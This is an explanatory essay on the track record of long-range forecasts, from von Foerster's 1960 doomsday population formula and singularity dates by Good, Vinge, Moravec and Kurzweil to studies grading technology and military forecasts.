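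Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) proposed in *Doomsday* that a human population's growth rate could rise with its size. People communicate and can form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at overcoming the hazards of nature. Biologists often assume instead that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food.

The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

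N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

An exponent of exactly 1 would give the kN² equation above. The formula's typical error was about 7%, over a period in which the population grew more than tenfold. In the formula, the population becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The exact day was partly a joke, since it was a Friday the 13th and von Foerster's birthday, and the statistical margin was 5.5 years either way. But von Foerster and his colleagues did claim they could "predict doomsday within approximately 10 years".

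The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations figures. The figure for 2026 is a projection.

| Date | Population from the formula | United Nations figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 7% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | More than three times too high |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 billion | Failed |

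For more than thirty years, until the mid-1990s, the population was larger than the forecast. In 1980 the formula gave 4.0 billion people, but there were about 4.4 billion. Anyone who checked the forecast then, twenty years after publication, would have concluded that doomsday would come sooner than predicted.

The formula's predictions became biologically impossible before they reached infinity. Its annual growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the predicted population becomes infinite. That comes to about 14% in 2020, when the true rate was about 1%, and 25% by the end of 2022. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so 25% growth would have required every one of them to bear a child that year and nobody to die. The formula gives a population of 179 billion for 13 November 2025.

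The fit failed because birth rates fell. The theory depended on a loop in which more people produced better technology, and better technology allowed more people to live. Technology continued to improve, but people stopped using the gains to raise larger families. As societies became richer, fewer children died, more girls went to school, contraception became common and families moved to cities. Parents chose to have fewer children, and the average number of births per woman worldwide fell from about five in the early 1960s to a little over two today. Population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%.

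Von Foerster and colleagues had described this possibility. Their subtitle said that the population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown", which it did not. They called for a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism that would hold the average family to just over two children, and expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. They also said, "with considerable confidence", that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations. They were right about food production in general, which has grown faster than the population since 1960.

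They also ran their formula backward, which put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. They treated this as a joke, and as a sign that the assumption of communicating people no longer made sense that far back. That assumption may also fail at the future end of the curve.

### Good's argument without a date

I. J. Good argued that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once there was an ultraintelligent machine, one better than any person at every intellectual activity, that could design other machines. He made the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which bibliographies date to 1965 or 1966. Yudkowsky quotes the passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

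Such a machine would by definition be the better designer, but the explosion also requires that improvements not become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. Suppose that each new generation of machines is twice as capable as the last and that the first redesign takes a year. If every later redesign takes half as long as the previous one, the total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds two years, and growth is hyperbolic. If every redesign takes a year, growth is exponential. If each takes twice as long as the last because the easy improvements came first, growth is only linear.

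Good's argument is compatible with all three cases. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, says that which case holds depends on the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", the use of intelligence to produce more intelligence, and calls this an open problem.

The argument also leaves open when anyone will build the first ultraintelligent machine, a question Good addressed separately. SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good*, a page in an online collection of failed predictions, quotes him as saying it was "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. On the usual view, nobody did. But the phrase commits him only to a probability just over 50%, so this was a small miss. It also doesn't count against his argument about what such a machine would do once built.

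### Vinge, Moravec and the price of computing

According to Fisher and Severini, in 1983 Vinge published the first claim that a technological singularity was inevitable. He thought nobody could yet predict the technical process that would lead to it, but that this did not matter. Ten years later, in a paper for NASA, he described several routes to superhuman intelligence, including more powerful computers, large networks, close connections between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He also gave a new reason to expect a singularity, arguing that a superintelligent machine would be so valuable to whoever had it first that competitors would not hold back from building one.

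Vinge based his date largely on computer hardware, which had improved at a steady pace for decades. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for thirty years. So that nobody could accuse him of moving the date, he added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

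Vinge, who died in 2024, kept to that schedule in *The Technological Singularity* (2010), his notes for a talk, and called a singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the relatively near future. He was right that it would not happen before 2005, and the window remains open for another four years. Even if no singularity has happened by 2031, his forecast can't be scored precisely, because he said he would be "surprised" and did not give a probability.

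To get a date from a hardware trend, a forecaster also needs to know how much hardware is enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an estimate in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He started with the retina, which, like computer-vision programs, detects edges and motion, and estimated how many calculations a computer would need to match it. He then scaled this up to the whole brain and got about ten trillion operations a second. The computing power a dollar could buy had grown about a thousandfold every twenty years since 1900. If this continued, a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain's figure before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by about 2038.

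The hardware forecasts came true early. In 2008 a supercomputer costing about $100 million performed a thousand trillion operations a second, which was a hundred times the speed Moravec had forecast, at ten times the price. By 2017 a graphics card costing under $1,000 could perform ten trillion operations a second. But neither machine had anything like human intelligence, because nobody knew how to write software that would produce it.

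Today's methods need a great deal of computing to learn. A brain working at Moravec's rate for thirty years would perform about 10²² operations. Outside estimates for the training of GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵, roughly two thousand times as many. A forecaster who accepts Moravec's trend but uses this larger requirement would get a date about 22 years later, since 2,000 is about eleven doublings at two years each. Kurzweil used the same kind of reasoning for his dates, which are later than 2010 partly because he allowed extra time for software.

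### Later curves with dates near our own

Other writers have fitted curves to all of history. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, examined a list of milestones that Kurzweil had taken from the physicist Theodore Modis. It runs from the formation of the galaxy to the decoding of DNA. Korotayev calculated the rate at which milestones were arriving at each point, and found that it closely followed

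rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

This is a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2029. Korotayev points out that Kurzweil was mistaken to call the acceleration exponential, because an exponential curve has no singularity. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov had independently compiled a list that starts with the origin of life and gives 2027, close to the date for infinite population. Korotayev takes the agreement as evidence of a real regularity in the evolution of complexity. But he does not expect infinite progress, and thinks it more likely that these years mark an inflection point, after which change will slow down.

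The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because a historian chooses the milestones after the fact and knows more about recent events than distant ones. Suppose she lists events that took place 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years before she writes. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and each gap is 90% of the time from the earlier event to the year of writing. A graph of these events is a perfect hyperbola with its singularity in that year, even if the pace of change has been constant. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who noticed a similar pattern in his own list, suggested that it might only reflect how people allocate memory to past events. Panov worked independently of Kurzweil, but the problem remains, because two educated people of the same period would tend to remember the same things.

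Korotayev calculates that milestones such as the Industrial Revolution came about once a century around 1800. His formula also gives about five milestones between 2000 and late 2026, and a current rate of one a year. Even someone who counts modern AI as one of the five would have trouble naming the other four.

David Roodman avoided choosing milestones by using estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, he fitted a model of accelerating growth to estimates going back to 10,000 BCE. Because the model included random shocks, it gave a range of dates for infinite output, with a median of 2047. The economist Michael Kremer had explained in 1993 that output might accelerate because more people have more ideas, and everyone can use each idea.

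Roodman took his model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model had left something out. When he added natural resources that production could use up, the economy in the model could collapse instead of exploding. Growth in recent decades had also been slower than the model predicted, as we would expect if smaller families had weakened Kremer's loop. Roodman's work is better evidence that long-run growth has been unstable than that any particular event will happen in 2047.

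The early figures are another weakness. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued in 2020 that estimates of population and output from before the modern era are too unreliable to show a smooth acceleration. The estimates also fit thousands of years of slow growth followed by a single jump at the Industrial Revolution. The economist Robin Hanson had proposed a similar alternative, in which history is a series of periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the last. His version allows for another jump, but its date can't be found by extending a curve.

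### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize, looked for signs of a singularity in current economic data. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, he defined a singularity as a point after which improvements in computing would make economic growth accelerate sharply.

In his model this depends on how easily computers can replace other things. If machines are good substitutes for workers, firms will buy more machines as prices fall, and an increasing share of income will go to the machines' owners. Firms can add machines much faster than the population grows, so total growth will speed up. If machines still need people to work with them, the shortage of people will limit growth however cheap computing becomes. Similarly, faster progress in computing raises overall growth only if consumers spend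 an increasing share of their money on its products. If they spend the savings on haircuts and nursing care, slow-growing industries will make up more of the economy.

Nordhaus turned these conditions into seven tests, mostly using American data. Five were negative, including the test of whether productivity growth was accelerating. The other two were positive, because capital's share of income was rising and so was information technology's share of capital. Both trends were slow, and when he extrapolated them, the singularity was still about a century away.

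His estimate of a century is also an extrapolation, and it would be shorter if the trends became steeper. His data end before the boom in AI investment that followed the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Anyone can repeat the tests with newer figures, since governments publish statistics on productivity, wages and investment every year.

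## How accurate have Ray Kurzweil's predictions been?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on machines that read print aloud and recognise speech, has made hundreds of checkable predictions, while most people who have predicted a date for the singularity have made only one or two. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and the first two of those years have passed.

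### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil began collecting data on technology around 1980 because he thought most inventions failed through bad timing. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he writes that the price and capacity of information technology follow smooth exponential curves, even through wars and recessions. He calls this the law of accelerating returns.

A single technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, so a graph of its progress looks like an S. Progress in vacuum tubes levelled off in the 1950s, when engineers could no longer make them smaller and cheaper. Transistors replaced them, and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. Kurzweil counts five such technologies since the American census of 1890, which used punched-card machines. Moore's law, the doubling of components on a chip about every two years,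 describes only the fifth. Fisher and Severini point out that Vinge, unlike Kurzweil, did not separate the individual technologies from the overall trend.

The growth produced by a series of S-curves depends on when each new technology arrives and how much it adds. Suppose that each technology multiplies computing power per dollar by 1,000 over twenty years and then stops improving. If a successor is always ready, computing power per dollar grows exponentially, by a factor of 1,000 every twenty years. If each successor arrives ten years late, the same gain takes thirty years. If each adds much less than the one before, computing power per dollar eventually levels off.

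Kurzweil expects computing power to grow exponentially because engineers use the latest computers to design the next ones. He thinks the growth rate has also risen, with the doubling time for computing power per dollar falling from three years in the early twentieth century to about one by 2000. He restricts this "law of accelerating returns" to information technologies, which need very little material or energy to handle each bit. He doesn't expect the number of blades on a razor, for example, to keep doubling just because it went from one to four.

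### How he gets to 2029 and 2045

Like Moravec, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power and looked for the year in which computers would match it. In 1999 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

He expected a supercomputer to reach this speed by 2009 and a $4,000 computer to reach it by 2019. He allowed about ten more years for the software, which he thought researchers would develop largely by scanning the brain and copying its methods. He therefore predicted that a machine would be able to pass the Turing test by 2029.

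The 2045 date comes from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where Kurzweil used a rounder figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second for the brain. He projected that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, it buys a billion times that, or 10³⁵. Ten billion human brains would manage 10²⁶, so the machines built in that year would have a billion times the capacity of all humanity. He expected machines to match humanity's capacity in the early 2030s but did not count that as a singularity. The date therefore depends on the threshold he chose as well as on the trend in computing.

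Kurzweil's 2045 forecast also depends on growth becoming faster. For the computing power that $1,000 buys to rise from 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2020 to 10²⁶ in 2045, it must double 33 times in 25 years, or once every nine months. If each doubling took two years, it would not reach that level until about 2086. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, nevertheless keeps his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity.

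### The gradings

Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 in a 2010 essay. He counted 147 and rated 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant he expected the prediction to come true within the next year or two. Adding the first two groups gave him a success rate of 86%. According to Luu's *Futurist predictions*, others often repeat this figure, including the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who called it "stunning". Diamandis was not a neutral judge, since he and Kurzweil founded Singularity University, which charged executives $15,000 for a nine-day course on accelerating technologies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*.

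Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, organised an outside check of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split the forecasts into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. They made 531 ratings, and Olivia Schaefer rated all 172 statements. A separate group worked through the list on Youtopia, a website where volunteers earn points for good works.

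Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 people made 3,078 ratings. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the breakdown as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

| Grading | Year predicted | Statements | Assessors | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 1 | 86% | 14% (12% of it "partially correct") |
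| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 172 | 9 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 2009 | 171 | Several | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | 2019 | 105 | 34 | 24% | 67% |

The drop in accuracy between the 2009 and 2019 predictions is probably a little smaller than it looks. Armstrong gave the 2009 predictions two extra years to come true, but the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* were to judge only whether a statement was true in 2019.

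These percentages don't take into account how hard the predictions were. Armstrong told his assessors not to penalise trivial ones, so "computers will get faster" would have counted as true. He thought that even 30% was much better than chance, but nobody has worked out what score guessing would get on predictions like these. It would be fairer to compare Kurzweil's predictions with other people's from 1999, most of which Armstrong suspected would have done worse.

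### Why Kurzweil's grades are higher

Kurzweil's leniency toward predictions that were nearly right explains only a small part of the gap. Without the 12 predictions he graded "essentially correct," his own score is still 78%. If we count as correct every statement that Armstrong's first volunteers couldn't decide, their score for him rises to only 54%. The main disagreement is over the predictions he graded as fully correct, and the grades for many of those depend on the meaning of an everyday word.

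One such prediction was that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", such as rings and earrings. Kurzweil marked it correct, pointing to phones in shirt pockets, music players clipped to sleeves and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He argued that "common" did not mean all computers would be like this. But a phone in a pocket isn't embedded in the shirt, and few people in 1999 would have taken the prediction to include one.

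Kurzweil also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be "commonly used", and he marked this correct because most image sensors and tiny mechanical sensors had stacked layers. In the same assessment, he cited analysts who expected the main new method of stacking chips to reach 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. His wording is therefore misleading about chips in general, although it is true of sensors.

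He gave different grades to two predictions that are almost the same. In his list, he graded the prediction that people would create "the majority of text" by dictation as partially correct. In the section on education, he graded the prediction that "most textual language is created by speaking" as wrong.

In a second post on the method, *Assessing Kurzweil* told the volunteers to give the predictions no benefit of the doubt. They had to decide what words like "many" and "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and whether that reader could have profited from believing the prediction. Armstrong had already graded ten predictions himself, finding five true to some extent and four false. He then read Kurzweil's essay and noticed that Kurzweil had resolved nearly every ambiguity in his own favour. In *Kurzweil's predictions*, Armstrong allows that Kurzweil may have bent his words, been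 misled by hindsight, or meant something different from what he wrote.

Some of the volunteers' ratings may be too harsh. The volunteers could have overlooked new products, and splitting a passage into separate statements can turn one mistake into several. Splitting can also add easy successes. For example, Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor marked the first half false and the second half true.

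Kurzweil complains that his critics quote his failed predictions and ignore the rest, and he mentions one who discussed only eight of the 147. The objection is fair when an article picks a few examples. It doesn't apply to Armstrong's gradings, because they covered the whole list and each volunteer received the statements in random order.

### Hardware, software and everyday use

Forecasts about computing have generally done better than those about other technologies, and Kurzweil's hardware forecasts for 2009 were good. He said that a $1,000 computer would perform about a trillion calculations a second, and by then a buyer could build one with a fast graphics card. He also predicted that supercomputers would perform 20,000 trillion calculations a second. The fastest machine of 2009 ran at about a tenth of that speed, but IBM's Sequoia reached it in 2012, only three years late.

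The forecast for 2019 was much worse. Kurzweil expected a $4,000 computer (about $6,000 after inflation) to perform 20 thousand trillion calculations a second. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) says that an Apple iMac Pro costing over $10,000 was about 1,000 times too slow. That computer was a poor choice for the comparison, since graphics cards offered more speed for the money. Four of the best consumer cards of the time would have fitted the budget and together performed about 54 trillion ordinary calculations a second. That is still almost 400 times too slow, or about 50 times if we count the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use. Kurzweil's two forecasts implied that computing power per dollar would grow about 5,000-fold between 2009 and 2019, but it grew only roughly tenfold when measured in ordinary calculations.

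Kurzweil also expected chips made from carbon nanotubes by 2019, but manufacturers still used silicon. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought the software predictions had held up better than those about hardware and biology. Kurzweil had forecast wide use of neural networks, live captions and machine translation in conversation when existing methods gave little reason to expect them. Several of these arrived only shortly before the 2019 deadline.

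Kurzweil's predictions about how people would live were often his weakest. The 2020 assessors agreed unanimously on five statements, all of which they called false. These described lifelike virtual reality, including phone calls in which a projected image could pass for a person in the room, and a "tactile environment" that people would often prefer for sex even when their partner was nearby. Kurzweil also predicted that life expectancy would pass 100 years, but it was about 79 in the United States. The New Atlantis singled out his forecast of continued economic expansion in 2009, when the world was in a deep recession.

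Kurzweil expected most meetings and teaching to take place remotely by 2019. This was false in 2019 but came true for a time in 2020. Video calls had been good enough for years, but most people did not want to use them for everything until the pandemic gave them a reason. No one could have used a trend in computing power to predict when that change would happen.

### Modis's objection

Kurzweil used the physicist Theodore Modis's milestones as evidence that change was accelerating, but in a 2002 article Modis fitted an S-curve to them and concluded that the pace of change was already near its peak and would soon decline. He later called the singularity a myth, arguing that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever and that a series of small S-curves can form part of a larger one.

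The early part of an S-curve is very hard to tell from an exponential. In the standard version, the growth rate is

growth rate = r(1 − N/K)

Here r is the initial rate, N is the present level and K is the ceiling. Growth has slowed by only a tenth when N is 10% of K, and by half when N is 50% of K. A list of historical milestones is too rough to show a slowdown of a tenth. Modis also had to treat his milestones as equally important, which is a matter of judgment, so his prediction of a decline is also uncertain.

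Kurzweil answers such objections by arguing that individual technologies level off, but new ones take over. He accepts that physics sets a final limit to computing and calculates that we will reach it late in this century. He and Modis therefore agree that the curve must eventually bend but disagree about when. The history of computing partly supports Kurzweil, since transistors replaced vacuum tubes. But the law holds only if successors arrive on time, and the shortfall in 2019 shows that progress can slow for a decade while engineers look for them. His answer is weaker for the history of life and civilisation, where nobody can measure performance per dollar.

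### What this means for 2029

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) found Kurzweil's predictions "surprisingly good" but his own assessment of them very inaccurate, which the researchers thought cast doubt on his later forecasts. The doubt applies mainly to his confidence. The volunteers' favourable ratings fell from 42% for ten-year predictions to 24% for twenty-year ones, and his 2029 date for human-level AI was a thirty-year forecast. That date would move to 2039 if he is usually ten years early, or to 2059 if everything takes twice as long as he expects. His record doesn't fit either rule well, because some predictions came true on time and others were never close. For example, he predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997.

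Kurzweil's list of predictions is mostly about gadgets and habits, so its accuracy is also weak evidence for his forecast of human-level AI by 2029. The performance of current systems is better evidence, and it has made that date look much more plausible than it did in 1999. If a machine meets a reasonable definition of human-level AI by 2029, Kurzweil will have been closer than the median estimate of 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey of experts.

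He would still have been wrong about how it happened. In 2010 he cited the Blue Brain Project's plan to simulate a human-scale neocortex, the brain's outer layer, by 2018, which the project did not achieve. Today's language models instead learned mostly from text. Computing power per dollar was also far lower than he predicted, and AI companies made up for it by spending billions of dollars on data centres.

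One version of Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is a bet with agreed rules. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000, payable to the winner's chosen charity, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Three judges will each question the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and must also be ranked at least as human as two of the three people. This is much harder than the five-minute conversations in which GPT-4.5 succeeded in 2025. In a film Kurzweil made about the singularity, the computer fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. He argues that this would make his prediction "essentially correct", though he accepts that Kapor would win the bet.

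## How accurate are long-range technology forecasts in general?

Armstrong's volunteers rated 42% of Kurzweil's ten-year forecasts and 24% of his twenty-year forecasts favourably. To judge whether that is a good record, we need to compare it with other people's forecasts that looked similarly far ahead, but few researchers have collected those results. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found that most studies of forecast accuracy deal with subjects such as company earnings and elections, and that most of those about technology cover forecasts of only three to five years. The few that cover ten years or more report success rates from 10% to 76%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the rules graders used.

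### Two sets of forecasts from the 1960s

In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published one of the first large expert surveys about the distant future, for the RAND Corporation. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity reduces the influence of famous or forceful members. About 80 people took part, in panels on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons.

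Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, graded 61 of these forecasts by when the events happened. A forecast succeeded if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. An event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Eleven of the 61 succeeded, or 18%. (Mullins gives the rate as 16.4%, which would be ten out of 61.) Several forecasts were hard to grade because they described things that already existed. For example, the experts expected the military to have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, but soldiers had carried the bazooka since 1942.

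*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener, did better. It lists 100 technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with scientific and industrial experience to rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower.

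About 45% of the forecasts on the list passed. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses of lasers. Human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive missile defence were among the lowest rated. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, while no other field did better than about 50%.

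Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected many more of their forecasts to come true than did. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, cites their remark that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates behind the list. They also gave 25 "less likely" possibilities, described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Those odds run from about 17% to 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they put every item on the main list above 83%. If they gave each item a 90% chance and 45 of the 100 came true, their Brier score would be 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. But Kahn and Wiener never gave a number for any single item, and they wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict the future.

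### Grading forecasts by their dates

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) began as a project for the US Department of Defense and covered about 300 forecasts. It applied the 30% rule that Mullins, a co-author, later used. According to Kott and Perconti, 38–39% of the forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those eleven or more years ahead.

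The team recorded nine attributes of each forecast, including its subject, country of origin and type of publication. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, gave the most accurate forecasts. The events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, but the experts were worse at predicting when.

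A larger follow-up in 2012 checked 1,055 forecasts from 300 documents. According to the summary in New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), forecasts based on numerical trends again did better than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts did better than longer ones.

Open Philanthropy then paid for a study of forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, including Gordon and Helmer's. Mullins's team took 769 forecasts from 16 documents, among them *The Limits to Growth*, United Nations projections and two NASA reports, and could check 435. Of these, 152 (35%) succeeded. The success rate was 37% for technology forecasts, 41% for population forecasts and 18% for economic forecasts, the lowest of any category.

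Unlike the earlier studies, this one found that the success rate did not fall for longer-range forecasts. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. These similar rates do not mean equal precision, because the margin for error widens from three years for a ten-year forecast to nine for a thirty-year one. But Fye and colleagues used the same margin and still found a steep decline, so the choice of forecasts is a likelier reason for the difference. Fye and colleagues used only technology forecasts and left out those more than twenty years ahead. Mullins's documents included many population projections, and Open Philanthropy had chosen the documents partly for their careful analysis.

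Mullins also concluded that every method beat a random guess, which would succeed 21% of the time. This is wrong for expert opinion, which had a success rate of 17% after outliers were removed. Mullins started from the assumption that each method was at least as good as guessing, and tested for evidence that it was worse. There was too little evidence to reject that assumption for experts, but this does not show that they beat guessing. The conclusion holds for trend analysis, computer models and scenarios, which all had success rates above 30% in reasonably large samples.

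### Working prototypes and large markets

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, asked whether a technology was ready by the predicted date and ignored how widely it was used. Armies often wait for a war before buying new weapons in quantity, so a count of weapons in service would partly reflect politics. They collected 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel by an army intelligence officer. A statement counted as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a complete system that had passed its tests, was on sale or was in at least experimental use. Ten senior army scientists graded the statements and could give partial credit.

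The average score was 0.76, the highest among the larger studies. Of the 81 statements, 66 (81%) were at least half true. A third measure gave 89%, because it accepted any statement that pointed to a promising and active area of research, even if nobody had built the system. It measures usefulness more than accuracy. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defends this kind of standard, arguing that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. The standard may suit someone choosing research projects, but it is little help to anyone who wants to know when a technology will arrive.

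Statements about sensors, communications, command and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles. Part of the gap may come from how Kott and Perconti compiled the list, which included conflicting forecasts. One forecaster said that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, while two others expected an aircraft to carry a laser that could destroy another aircraft. A similar pair of statements disagreed about electromagnetic guns. These four statements were among only nine about direct-fire weapons, the category with the lowest average, 0.50. Since the statements in each pair could hardly both be true, they lowered the category's average regardless of what happened.

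The 0.76 figure may also be too high. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to grade. The graders worked for an organisation that develops such technologies, so they may have been generous in judging whether a system was ready. But the assessment appeared in 2018, when the forecasts still had two years left to come true. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, changing "it is possible, if research succeeds" to "will be available", which made some cautious forecasts more likely to score poorly.

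*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) used a far more demanding rule. Funk examined the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had chosen in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005. The magazine said they would soon have "a profound impact on the economy and on how we live and work". Funk took this to mean large sales and looked up the size of each market, mostly for 2015. Only four exceeded $10 billion: data mining, power grid control, biometrics and distributed storage. Fourteen were below $100 million, and seven, including "universal translation", were too vague to find figures for.

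Funk also looked for technologies that the magazine had missed, which hardly any other study has done. He found eight that reached $10 billion by 2015 and had appeared in their successful form only after 2003, including smartphones, cloud computing, tablets and social networking. He blames the magazine's reliance on university researchers, who drew its attention to scientific fields such as metabolomics instead of products that cheaper chips and faster internet connections would soon make possible.

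But sales are a crude measure of impact, and the result depends on the year in which they are counted. Natural language processing, one of the magazine's choices for 2001, had a market of only $1–5 billion in Funk's figures. The field has since produced today's chatbots, so a grader in 2026 would probably count it as one of the magazine's best predictions.

Kott and Perconti also describe a much smaller study by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011). In 1981 a Delphi panel had predicted that nine possible developments in mental health care would happen by 2011 and that nine others would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Someone who tossed a coin for each would do that well about 5% of the time.

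| Study | Forecasts graded | Years ahead | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mullins, on Gordon and Helmer's Delphi study | 61 | 10–36 | Event within 30% of the forecast distance | 18% |
| Albright, on Kahn and Wiener | 100 | Up to 33 | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | 1–10 | Event within 30% of the forecast distance | 38–39% |
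| The same study | Part of the same 300 | 11 or more | The same | 14% |
| Mullins, all documents | 435 | 10–36 | The same | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | About 20–30 | System tested, on sale or in use, with partial credit | 76% |
| Funk | 40 | 10–14 | Sales above $10 billion | 10% |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 | 30 | Correct answer on whether it would happen | 72% |

### Asimov, Clarke, Heinlein and other futurists

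Individual futurists have an equally mixed record. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the small consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions that Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein had made about the future outside their novels. He wanted to know whether long-range forecasting had failed as badly as people often say. Arb marked each prediction as correct, incorrect, or ambiguous or nearly right, and also rated its difficulty. Excluding the ambiguous or nearly right predictions, Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 37%.

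In his essay *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine*, Karnofsky saw many hits as well as many misses, and thought this record gave no good reason to dismiss long-range forecasting as hopeless.

Dan Luu, a software engineer, disagreed later that year. His review of futurists scored Kurzweil at 7%, far below the harshest earlier grading, and the physicist Michio Kaku at 3%. He found many of Alvin Toffler's predictions too vague to grade. People who wrote about an industry they knew in detail did much better. The programmer Steve Yegge, for example, was right about half the time.

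One cause of the disagreement is the treatment of doubtful cases. Arb counted 129 of Clarke's predictions as correct, 148 as incorrect and 48 as ambiguous or nearly right. Clarke scores 47% if we leave out the last group, 40% if we count it as wrong and 54% if we count it as right. That range is too small to explain a score of 7%. Luu was also much stricter about details, failing predictions that had the right general idea but the wrong specifics, and he mostly graded different people.

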